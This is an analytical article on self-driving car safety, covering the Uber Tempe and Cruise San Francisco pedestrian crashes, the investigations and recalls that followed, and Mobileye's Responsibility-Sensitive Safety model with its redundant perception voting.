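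Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that a second person can also spot hazards and remind the first to pay attention. Other developers, including GM's Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber also had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest, so managers knew that more than one operator was breaking the rule. There is no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

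### How the Board divided the responsibility

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety. The Board also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

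The Board's statement of probable cause does not mention the software. The Board considered software errors normal in a system under development, and faulted Uber for failing to manage the risk they created. Jaywalking was foreseeable, since Uber trained operators to deal with it and operators said they met jaywalkers routinely, but the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

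In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green argues that the NTSB correctly describes the operator's loss of vigilance as inevitable, but then inexplicably names her as the probable cause. This is a reasonable criticism of the system's design, since a different operator on the same route would have been just as prone to inattention. But it should not excuse her altogether, because she broke a rule she knew about, and streaming a show for a whole trip is more than a lapse of attention. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber's management had been complacent too. By his account, Uber removed the second operator because everything seemed to be going well.

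The outcomes of the criminal cases matched the Board's ranking of causes. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that Uber had planned some technical changes before the crash.

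| At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|
| A new label wiped out an object's history | The software keeps the history |
| No assumption that pedestrians may cross away from a crosswalk | Crossing mid-block is a possible goal |
| One-second suppression of emergency braking | No suppression |
| Hard braking only if it would prevent the crash | Hard braking to soften a crash as well |
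| Braking builds up at no more than 5 m/s³ | Limit raised to 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and braking off | Both on |
| One operator, with recordings rarely checked | Two operators, and a camera that detects when the driver looks away |
| Speeds up to 45 mph | Speeds up to 25 mph |

Uber also created a separate safety department and made its safety and training teams independent of the people developing the system.

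When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 m and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to prevent the crash. This was a useful check that the repairs worked in this case. But Uber's engineers knew the case when they made the repairs, so the test is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

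Uber also reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. Braking from 25 mph takes less than a third of the distance needed from 45 mph, so the software can wait longer for better evidence before it has to brake hard. The tests therefore did not establish whether the software could have done without the delay at 45 mph.

### Should the factory system stay on?

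The main argument for leaving a factory braking system active is that it works independently of the self-driving software. In Tempe, Uber's three types of sensor fed one piece of software, which lost track of Herzberg's movement whichever sensor had detected her. Volvo's system had its own sensors and code from another company, and it did not need Uber's software to label her correctly. It was also already in the car. Zuby charged in *Fatal Uber self-driving crash would have been avoided* (2018) that Uber had chosen to "forgo a safety net" while it taught an unproven system to drive.

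Uber resolved the technical obstacles within nine months by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority when both triggered emergency braking.

Needless braking is a harder problem. Carmakers tune these systems for cars with human drivers, who can often override a mistake. In tests of driver assistance for IIHS's *Reality check* (2018), a Tesla Model 3 slowed unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles, seven of them at tree shadows. The car was using adaptive cruise control, and IIHS judged the events harmless because the braking was mild and brief, unlike emergency braking. A robotaxi also drives far more than a private car. At an error rate that gives a commuter one false stop a month, a robotaxi on the road for 14 hours a day would make one every other day.

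A factory system can also disrupt a sound manoeuvre. If it brakes hard while the planner is steering around an obstacle, the tyres have less grip left for steering. A backup with a limited speed range may also add little if the developer's own system brakes earlier and just as hard.

These objections are stronger for a mature robotaxi than for Uber's test car. Uber expected its software to make mistakes, so it had an operator on board, and its own emergency braking was weaker than the factory system it had switched off. At that stage, keeping the factory system on would have been worth some extra needless stops. A developer that wants to remove the factory system later should first have to show that its replacement does everything the original did, including braking when a crash is already unavoidable.

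Even if Uber had left City Safety on, its effect would have depended on which system had priority. In Volvo's simulations, City Safety starts to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, when Uber's planner still had a plan to steer around Herzberg that it classed as valid. If the planner had priority whenever it had a valid plan, City Safety could not have braked until that plan failed 0.2 seconds later. The NTSB says only that the priority Uber and Volvo agreed on depends on the circumstances.

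## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: the stop manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a vehicle with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, which belonged to the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise and had nobody in it, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled away with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

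In Tempe, Uber had suppressed or switched off the systems that could have braked, but Cruise's systems were on, and investigators found no broken sensor or software fault. After the collision, one of Cruise's systems began moving the car out of traffic, as Cruise had designed it to do in some cases, and dragged the woman along the road.

Most of what is known comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator, with much of the engineering blacked out. Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman,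 2024). He recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the most favorable light possible.

### Eight seconds before the impact, nine seconds after

The robotaxi and a Nissan waited side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction. The woman then stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

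| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | 5.5 mph | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 s | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 s | 15 mph | She stops in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −1.17 s | 17.9 mph | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 m from the point of impact |
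| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | The robotaxi's software commands braking and a swerve to the right |
| 0 s | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 s | Braking | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | 0 mph | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | Up to 7.7 mph | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 s | Slowing | A fault monitor triggers a stop |
| 8.8 s | 0 mph | It stops for good, with a rear wheel on her legs |

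The robotaxi sped up for the whole 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be clear before it arrived. Koopman argues that the acceleration may still have broken California's traffic law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed to protect them. Cruise could dispute this because the law says "or". The acceleration is harder to defend on engineering grounds, since a slower car would have been further back when she fell and would have needed less distance to stop.

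The software had a second warning by 4.8 seconds before the impact, when its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. It compared each path with the robotaxi's own and found no conflict, but it did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might hit each other. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024), Cruise staff later called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable for a car to hit someone and throw them into another lane.

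Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with the speeds it reports. At those speeds, the robotaxi was about 23 m short of the point of impact when the Nissan struck her. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² of braking used earlier, a car at 17.6 mph stops in about 8.4 m. Braking when she came off the Nissan would also have stopped the robotaxi in time, with about a metre to spare. The redacted pages may explain the discrepancy.

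Exponent calculated that the software had to request braking the moment she landed in the lane to avoid touching her. It did so about half a second later, and braking slowed the car by only 0.5 mph before the impact.

Cruise's software responded to an unidentified obstacle better than Uber's had. After the Nissan hit the woman, the software tracked her only intermittently, and most of what it detected in the lane was unlabelled "occupied space". It treated that space as a possible person and braked hard without waiting for a label.

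### The comparison with a human driver

Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that a driver typically takes 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and would then spend 1.1 to 1.2 seconds braking. That adds up to at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts.

If Exponent just added the two figures, it underestimated what a human driver could do. A braking car takes longer to reach the person than it would at full speed. A driver at 17.6 mph needs the reaction time plus about 0.6 seconds to avoid a collision, according to the formula in the section on automatic emergency braking. Someone who saw the Nissan hit her and began braking within 2.3 seconds would have stopped in time. That reaction time is towards the fast end of Exponent's range, and some drivers would have missed the first impact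 because of glare or the windscreen pillar. A driver who reacted only when she landed in the lane could not have stopped in time.

Exponent's finding about the next few seconds needs no such adjustment. An alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation", whereas the robotaxi stopped for only a twentieth of a second before driving on.

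### How a frontal collision became a side impact

The decision to move came from what Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) calls the Collision Detection Subsystem. It detects a collision and chooses what the car does next. Exponent's account, where Cruise left it legible, gives these steps:

1. The subsystem registers a collision when its sensor data exceed a threshold.
2. It sorts whatever the car has hit into two groups, vehicles and other large objects on one side, people and small objects on the other. Anything that isn't a vehicle or large object counts as a person.
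3. It works out whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right, using the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact.
4. It estimates how severe the collision was and selects a response. In an "emergency stop" the car stays where it is. In an "outermost lane stop" it pulls over to the edge of the road.

Under the rule in step 2, the subsystem didn't need a correct label for the woman. The error here was about her location, unlike in Tempe, where the software had misclassified the pedestrian.

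The pedestrian lay so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the subsystem recorded a side impact. It ranked that as less severe than a frontal impact and selected the outermost lane stop.

Even then, the robotaxi did not need to move, since it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the position as a valid place to stop, so the car drove on to find another. According to Quinn Emanuel, it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

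A monitor for mechanical trouble ended the dragging, without relying on detection of a person. The woman's body held the car back, and the left front wheel began to spin. The left rear wheel's rotation then diverged from that of the other wheels until the software classed the car as degraded and stopped it. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

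### Why the rule made sense

Suppose a cyclist glances off the rear door of a robotaxi and falls onto the road behind it. If the robotaxi stays in the traffic lane, it may get hit by another car or block an ambulance. Pulling over takes it out of traffic and away from the cyclist, so an outermost lane stop is a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition after that collision.

| | Person beside or behind the car | Person under the car |
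|---|---|---|
| Stay still | Blocks the lane, with some risk of a second crash | Right response |
| Pull over | Clears the lane | Drags the person |

The subsystem applied the rule correctly to a "side" impact. But the rule depended on whether anyone was under the car or touching it, and the subsystem inferred that from the side of the impact. This inference is usually right, but it failed when a person was lying on the ground right in front of the bumper. Cruise identified the same circumstance in its recall.

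A one-word label also omits how strong the evidence for it was. If the tracks make a side impact 90% likely and a frontal one 10% likely, the label is "side", and the rule that receives it does not account for the 10% chance of a frontal impact. In this case the estimate rested on a glimpse of one leg, but the car responded as it would have after a clear view.

Other parts of the car had two pieces of information, each of which contradicted a simple side impact. The driving software had braked for something in front of the car a quarter of a second before the impact. A quarter of a second after the impact, the front wheel went over an obstacle and set off the anti-lock brakes. Exponent does not describe any step that compared this information with the label, and if Cruise had such a step, it didn't prevent the pullover.

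The collision subsystem was also less separate than its name suggests. It had its own hardware for detecting contact, but it took the woman's position from the car's object tracking, which had lost track of her. An error in the part of the system that had failed to prevent the collision therefore also affected the response to it. This is likely to happen often, because in many of the collisions a car fails to avoid, its perception will already have been wrong.

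### Waiting for a second opinion

No other system was in a position to stop the manoeuvre. Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, could help a robotaxi that requested it, but they did not drive the cars or watch them continuously. This robotaxi requested help after the crash but did not wait for a response. The staff connected within five seconds, when the pullover was already under way, and one of them later recalled that you could "see and hear the bumps".

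Koopman argues that a car should not move at all after such a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including under the car, and that a brief wait for remote staff is worth the disruption. The case for this can be put as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that somebody is under or against the car, *D* the harm of dragging them, and *S* the harm from standing in the lane a little longer. Moving at once is justified only if

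*p* × *D* < *S*

Remote staff connected in seconds, so *S* is the risk of blocking a city street for perhaps another 15 seconds. If dragging someone is a thousand times worse than *S*, the car should move only when *p* is below one in a thousand. The car had just hit a probable pedestrian at nearly 19 mph, and no software could have established from its lidar's view that *p* was that low.

Keeping a car stopped after a crash also has risks. It can delay an ambulance, and San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and getting in the way at incidents. Koopman suspects that these complaints explain why Cruise programmed its cars to clear the lane so quickly, though the only reason given in the investigators' report is reaching a minimal risk condition. A ban on moving would also be wrong for a car that is on fire or standing on a railway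 crossing, and a remote connection can fail. These problems justify a few exceptions to a ban, but they don't justify pulling away after a twentieth of a second.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that the company nonetheless focused on correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first impact. Staff told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her, and kept saying so after senior staff knew it had moved again.

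In meetings with regulators on 3 October, Cruise played or tried to play a video that included the dragging, but nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Connection problems interrupted the video, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintains that it never saw that part. Cruise sent NHTSA the full recording the same day. It left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports to the agency, although the form calls for "post-crash details".

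Cruise's silence about the dragging allowed the faulty subsystem to stay on the road. On 3 October, the company's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Regulators who did not know about the dragging could not press Cruise to reverse that decision. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company paused its whole driverless fleet two days later, more than three weeks after the crash.

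Koopman thinks the poor disclosure, more than the crash, forced Cruise to shut down its operations. That is plausible, but the DMV gave two grounds for its order, and one was the car's behaviour towards the pedestrian. Full disclosure might have brought a suspension sooner, but it would probably have spared the company much of what followed. Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports.

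Whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone is less settled. Quinn Emanuel wrote in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to hide the facts, but the firm had not interviewed the regulators. That November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the settlement, which consists of a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement that defers prosecution.

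### What the recall settled

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems to update the Collision Detection Subsystem. Cruise reported that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe data, this shows that the engineers had fixed the case they were studying. Cruise did not explain in the recall how the new version recognises that a person may be under the car, so outsiders can't tell which other cases it would handle. A version that stays stopped after any collision with a possible person would cover more unforeseen cases than one that is only better at telling a frontal collision from a side one.

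Cruise estimated that the old subsystem would produce a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate. One crash isn't enough to show which rate is right, but it makes the lower one look doubtful. By Cruise's estimate, 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would have such a collision once every three and a half months to three years.

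The recall covered only what the car does after a collision, not its acceleration towards an occupied crosswalk or its failure to foresee a crash in the next lane. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise later left the robotaxi business, according to an NBC 6 report on a similar problem at another company.

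That company was Zoox. In May 2025 in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider ran into one of its unoccupied, stationary robotaxis and fell right beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the original collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a car that was stopped or barely moving could lose track of a person lying next to it and drive off. Zoox updated the software in 270 vehicles within two weeks.

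As in the Cruise crash, the software had lost track of a person on the ground close to the car, where sensors aimed down the road are least useful. But Zoox's filing doesn't mention a mislabelled impact or a pullover. The robotaxi was resuming its journey, so a better rule for choosing between an emergency stop and a pullover would not have stopped it from moving.

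## Mobileye: a formula for safe distance and three subsystems that vote

Uber and Cruise each repaired their software after one of their cars had hurt someone. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of cameras and chips for driver assistance, wanted rules that engineers could prove safe before a car reached the road. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules work only if the car perceives its surroundings correctly, so the paper also proposes that three separately built subsystems vote on whether the car is in danger.

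Amnon Shashua is Mobileye's chief executive. Intel bought the company for $15 billion in the year the paper appeared, according to The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018).

RSS expresses five common-sense driving rules mathematically. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way when another road user fails to yield. They should also be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

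### The safe distance

Suppose one car follows another along a lane. The car ahead may brake hard at any moment, and the car behind takes time to respond. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the rear car can still avoid a collision in the worst case that the model allows:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*kρ*² + (*v* + *kρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
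| *u* | Speed of the car ahead | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *k* | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | Weakest braking of the rear car afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | Hardest braking of the car ahead | 8 m/s² |

The terms with a plus sign give the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, including half a second in which it may still be speeding up. The term with a minus sign is the distance that the car ahead covers while braking. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. In the example

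*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

which is a gap of about two seconds at 45 mph. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 13 m |
| Car ahead can brake at up to 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Car ahead can stop instantly | 65 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 s to respond | 73 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues want regulators to choose these values. Cautious values cover more of what can happen on a road but produce longer gaps and slower traffic. Regulators could set different values for computers, which usually respond faster than people, and for wet or icy roads.

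### Proper response

When the gap falls below the safe distance, RSS requires a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than *k*. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must stay where it is. The car ahead must never brake harder than *B*.

The proof starts from the fact that the cars can't collide while the gap between them is safe. Any dangerous period must therefore begin when the gap shrinks to exactly *d*, which is long enough for a car that responds properly to stop without contact. The car either stops in time or gets back to a safe gap, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks to *d*.

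A similar formula covers sideways distance, with a small margin because cars always wobble a little in their lanes. Two cars side by side have no lengthwise gap between them, so they are in danger only if they drift too close sideways. The proper response is then to stop drifting. The car works out its response to each nearby road user separately and obeys the strictest limit. The definitions ensure that these limits never contradict one another. If every road user complied, no two would collide.

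In Mobileye's design, the planner scores up to about 10,000 possible manoeuvres, such as overtaking the car on the left, for qualities like comfort and progress. RSS then restricts the commands that the planner may issue, even if this rules out the highest-scoring manoeuvre.

### Where the proof stops

The mathematics is sound, so the disagreements are about its assumptions. One assumption is that other road users stay within the chosen bounds. A car that runs into a stationary lorry decelerates at far more than 8 m/s², and the car behind may then hit it despite having kept the safe distance. RSS requires an evasive manoeuvre if one is possible, but it can't guarantee that one will be possible.

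Checking each road user separately also misses collisions between two other road users. Cruise's software had the same gap in San Francisco. It compared the robotaxi's path with the woman's and with the Nissan's, but didn't compare those two paths with each other. RSS would have required the robotaxi to respond once she landed in its lane, when it was too late to stop.

RSS's biggest assumption is that the car's perception is correct. In Tempe, Elaine Herzberg was already on the road when the car was more than 100 m away, so RSS would have required it to brake. But a program applying the rule would have needed her position and sideways speed, and Uber's software kept discarding the tracking history it needed to calculate that speed.

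### Pedestrians and hidden areas

For pedestrians, RSS uses the same method with different numbers. It allows for the possibility that a person standing on a residential street might walk off in any direction. With a half-second delay and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the person would travel 50 cm between starting to move and stopping again. The car must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around the person.

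For someone running along such a street at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of about 15 m. But the same delay and braking would give about 5 m, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Priority depends on the street. Pedestrians have it on a typical residential street, so cars must yield. On a faster road with a pavement, or at a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, a car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that people will stay on the pavement. If someone steps out while the car can still stop, it must brake. If they step out too close for the car to stop and it hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

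RSS also lets engineers assume an upper limit on how fast a hidden road user is moving, because a car that had to allow for a person sprinting out from behind every parked van could hardly move. The limit can vary with the place and with who has priority. For a child behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that the child "will not perform a cut-in".

That limit largely determines how fast the car may go. Suppose the car passes 1.5 m from a row of parked vans at speed *v*, with a delay *t* of 0.5 s and braking *a* of 7 m/s². By the formula for the latest time to brake, it can avoid a person who steps out between the vans only if *t* + *v*/(2*a*) is no longer than the time that person takes to cover the 1.5 m.

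| Assumed pace of a hidden person | Highest speed at which the car can always stop |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s, a slow walk | 31 mph |
| 1.4 m/s, a normal walk | 18 mph |
| 2.7 m/s, the paper's runner | Under 2 mph |

RSS doesn't specify how fast a car should assume hidden pedestrians walk. Depending on that assumption, a car could comply at 30 mph or at walking pace. A regulator could set a higher assumed walking speed outside a school at drop-off time than on a main road at night, and the car would drive more slowly near the school. A manufacturer that makes the choice itself has a commercial reason to assume that hidden pedestrians walk slowly.

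### Blame and safety

The launch announcement, which the Edge AI and Vision Alliance reposted as *Intel and Mobileye Offer Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, promised a car that "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed". EE Times asked whether safety and assigning fault were the same. It then put the proposal to academics, whose first reaction was overwhelmingly positive. They applauded the company for taking on the hardest issue in the debate.

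A fleet can be free of fault under RSS and still be less safe than another. For example, two fleets might cover the same streets. One drives at the speed limit and hits ten people who step out too late for it to stop, while the other slows down beside parked cars and hits two. If RSS gives cars priority on those streets, neither fleet is at fault, but the first has hurt eight more people.

Mobileye replies that nobody wants the safest possible car. On its safety methodology page, the company points out that such a car would crawl along a street lined with parked vehicles and block traffic. Society already accepts some "reasonable risk" when it sets speed limits, and Mobileye wants regulators to define that risk formally for self-driving cars. In *Innovation Requires Originality*, the company says it published all the mathematics of RSS because it believes safety should not be proprietary.

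Publishing the formula is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, and a fair one to the charge that Mobileye ignores safety. Any driving rule has to accept some risk, and a published number is easier to challenge than a preference hidden in a neural network. But the choice of number affects how many people get hurt, and counting those people is a better measure of safety than whether the car was to blame.

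Mobileye has since added a requirement on how often a self-driving system may fail. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and to avoid unreasonable risk. The faster of the two imaginary fleets would fail the first requirement if it did worse than human drivers. For the second, the paper asks the system's provider to be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk, which leaves that decision to the provider wherever regulators have not made it.

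### Why a billion hours of driving would not be enough

The 2017 paper estimates that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving. It predicts that the public will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines, or one per billion hours, a target based partly on aviation standards. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles.

Even that distance would not settle the matter. If a system causes on average one death in *N* hours, the chance that it causes none in a test of *N* hours is

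(1 − 1/*N*)^*N* ≈ 0.37

So more than a third of such tests would end without a death, as would every test of a car that never kills anyone. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one death in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a death. A change to the planning software might introduce a new fault, so testers would have to start the count again after each change.

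According to the paper, simulation does not avoid this problem. Even if engineers show that a simulator predicts one version of the software perfectly, the next version might do something odd once in 100 million hours that confuses human drivers, and the simulator might not model how they react. Passing a fixed list of test scenarios is also weak evidence, because engineers can tune the car to the list.

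The argument is convincing for the target of one in a billion, but a less strict target could be chosen, such as being no worse than the paper's human driver. Showing that a car meets that target takes about three million hours of driving, or 90 million miles. A thousand robotaxis driving 100 miles a day each would cover that in two and a half years. Road tests can therefore show whether cars meet the less strict target, but only after the cars have carried passengers for a long time, and only if the software stays much the same.

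Mobileye's solution is to treat planning and perception differently. It relies on RSS for planning, where recordings are of little use because other drivers react to what the car does. Perception is easier to test on recordings because what a camera captures barely depends on which software is driving, so engineers can run each new version on the same stored data.

### Two out of three

Recording a billion hours of driving is still impractical because, by the paper's estimate, it would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. The paper therefore divides perception into three subsystems that use different technology. Each decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car acts on the majority decision.

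Let each subsystem miss a danger with probability *p* in an hour of driving, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two of them miss it or if all three do:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 3*p*²

The 3 is there because any of three pairs of subsystems can fail. This is the formula from the BMW example with three equal chances. The same calculation applies to needless braking, so the chance of either error is at most 6*p*². To keep that below one in a billion, each subsystem can fail no more than about once in 77,000 hours. This is the basis for the paper's claim that about 100,000 hours of recordings can replace a billion. For 95% confidence, each subsystem would need about 230,000 hours without an error, still far fewer than a billion.

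In the paper, two subsystems may fail together up to *c* times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This raises the bound to 6*cp*², which makes little difference if *c* is 2 or 3.

But 100,000 hours of testing can't show that *c* is small. If each subsystem fails once in 100,000 hours and *c* is 1,000, the vote would miss a danger about once in 3.3 million hours, which is 300 times the acceptable rate. A 100,000-hour recording would have only a 3% chance of containing even one such failure. Measuring joint failures directly would require most of the testing that the vote was supposed to avoid.

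So the case for independence has to come from engineering. Mobileye points out that radar works well in bad weather but can misread metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog and snow trouble both camera and lidar, but Mobileye expects the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there. It also expects these false reports to slow the car down, which would make a needless stop less harmful.

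These are good reasons to expect *c* to be far lower than it would be for three identical cameras. But they don't show that *c* is close to 1, and the next section describes experiments with separately written programs that give reason to doubt it. The subsystems can also share a fault for reasons unrelated to weather. For example, engineers may train all three on recordings that contain few wheelchair users.

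### A camera channel and a radar–lidar channel

Mobileye's best-known version of this idea has two channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes them as "two completely separate self-driving systems", each of which has to sense everything and build a complete picture of the road by itself. Many developers instead combine data from all their sensors into a single picture, with each sensor filling in what the others lack.

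This lets engineers test the channels one at a time. According to an article on MacSurfer, Mobileye sent out camera-only cars for this reason and did not necessarily plan to sell them that way. The article took a "red-light blunder" as a sign that the company might be well behind Waymo.

*The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, a Mobileye editorial reposted by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, compares the channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket. The chance that both phones crash at once is probably the product of their separate chances. But both will fail if they fall in a lake. Similarly, a parked van can hide a child from cameras, radar and lidar, and comparing the channels will not reveal the child.

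*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) estimates the reliability of the two-channel version. It assumes each channel goes 10,000 hours between failures and multiplies the two figures to get 100 million hours for the pair. The paper calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but its own estimate of one injury accident per 50,000 hours of human driving gives a ratio of 2,000.

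Multiplying the chances of error also works for only one kind of error at a time. With two channels, the designers have to decide what the car does when only one detects a danger.

| Rule for braking | Missed hazard | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| One subsystem decides | *p* | *p* |
| Either of two can brake | *p*² | 2*p* |
| Both of two must agree | 2*p* | *p*² |
| Any of three can brake | *p*³ | 3*p* |
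| Two of three must agree | 3*p*² | 3*p*² |

The entries are approximate and assume the channels fail independently. If either channel can brake, the car rarely misses a pedestrian but brakes needlessly twice as often as with one channel. Shashua made the same point about three sensors in a 2025 talk, saying that letting any one of them brake would triple the needless braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. Only the majority vote reduces both missed pedestrians and needless braking, and it requires a third subsystem.

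A developer could avoid voting by feeding all the sensors into one network and training it to combine them. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue against this in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, using an artificial example. Three sensors each err with a small probability *ε*. The right answer is easy to extract from two of them, representing radar and lidar, and hard to extract from the third, representing the camera. Training the three separately and taking a vote reduces the error to the order of *ε*². A single network trained on all three stays at an error of *ε* for about 1/*ε* times as long as it would take to learn the camera alone.

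A likely reason is that the network soon gets nearly every answer right from the easy sensors, leaving few mistakes from which to learn to use the camera. With an error rate of one in 1,000, it would need about 1,000 times as much training. The example is built with independent errors, and it shows that the problem can occur but not how often real driving networks get stuck this way. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also object that a network trained on human driving copies common bad habits, which they call the alignment problem, and present RSS as the remedy.

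### When the answer is not yes or no

Most driving decisions have more than two possible answers, so three systems may all disagree. They may place the lane in three slightly different positions, or one might steer left around an obstacle, another right, and the third straight ahead. Averaging left and right would send the car into the obstacle.

Mobileye's answer is the Primary–Guardian–Fallback design. It belongs to the approach in the company's 2024 paper *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems*, which AEEmobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises. The parts have different jobs, as Mobileye explains in its account of a 2024 event:

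- The primary is a complete self-driving system that proposes a trajectory.
- The guardian checks whether that trajectory is safe and feasible. It does not propose one of its own.
- The fallback is another complete self-driving system with its own trajectory.

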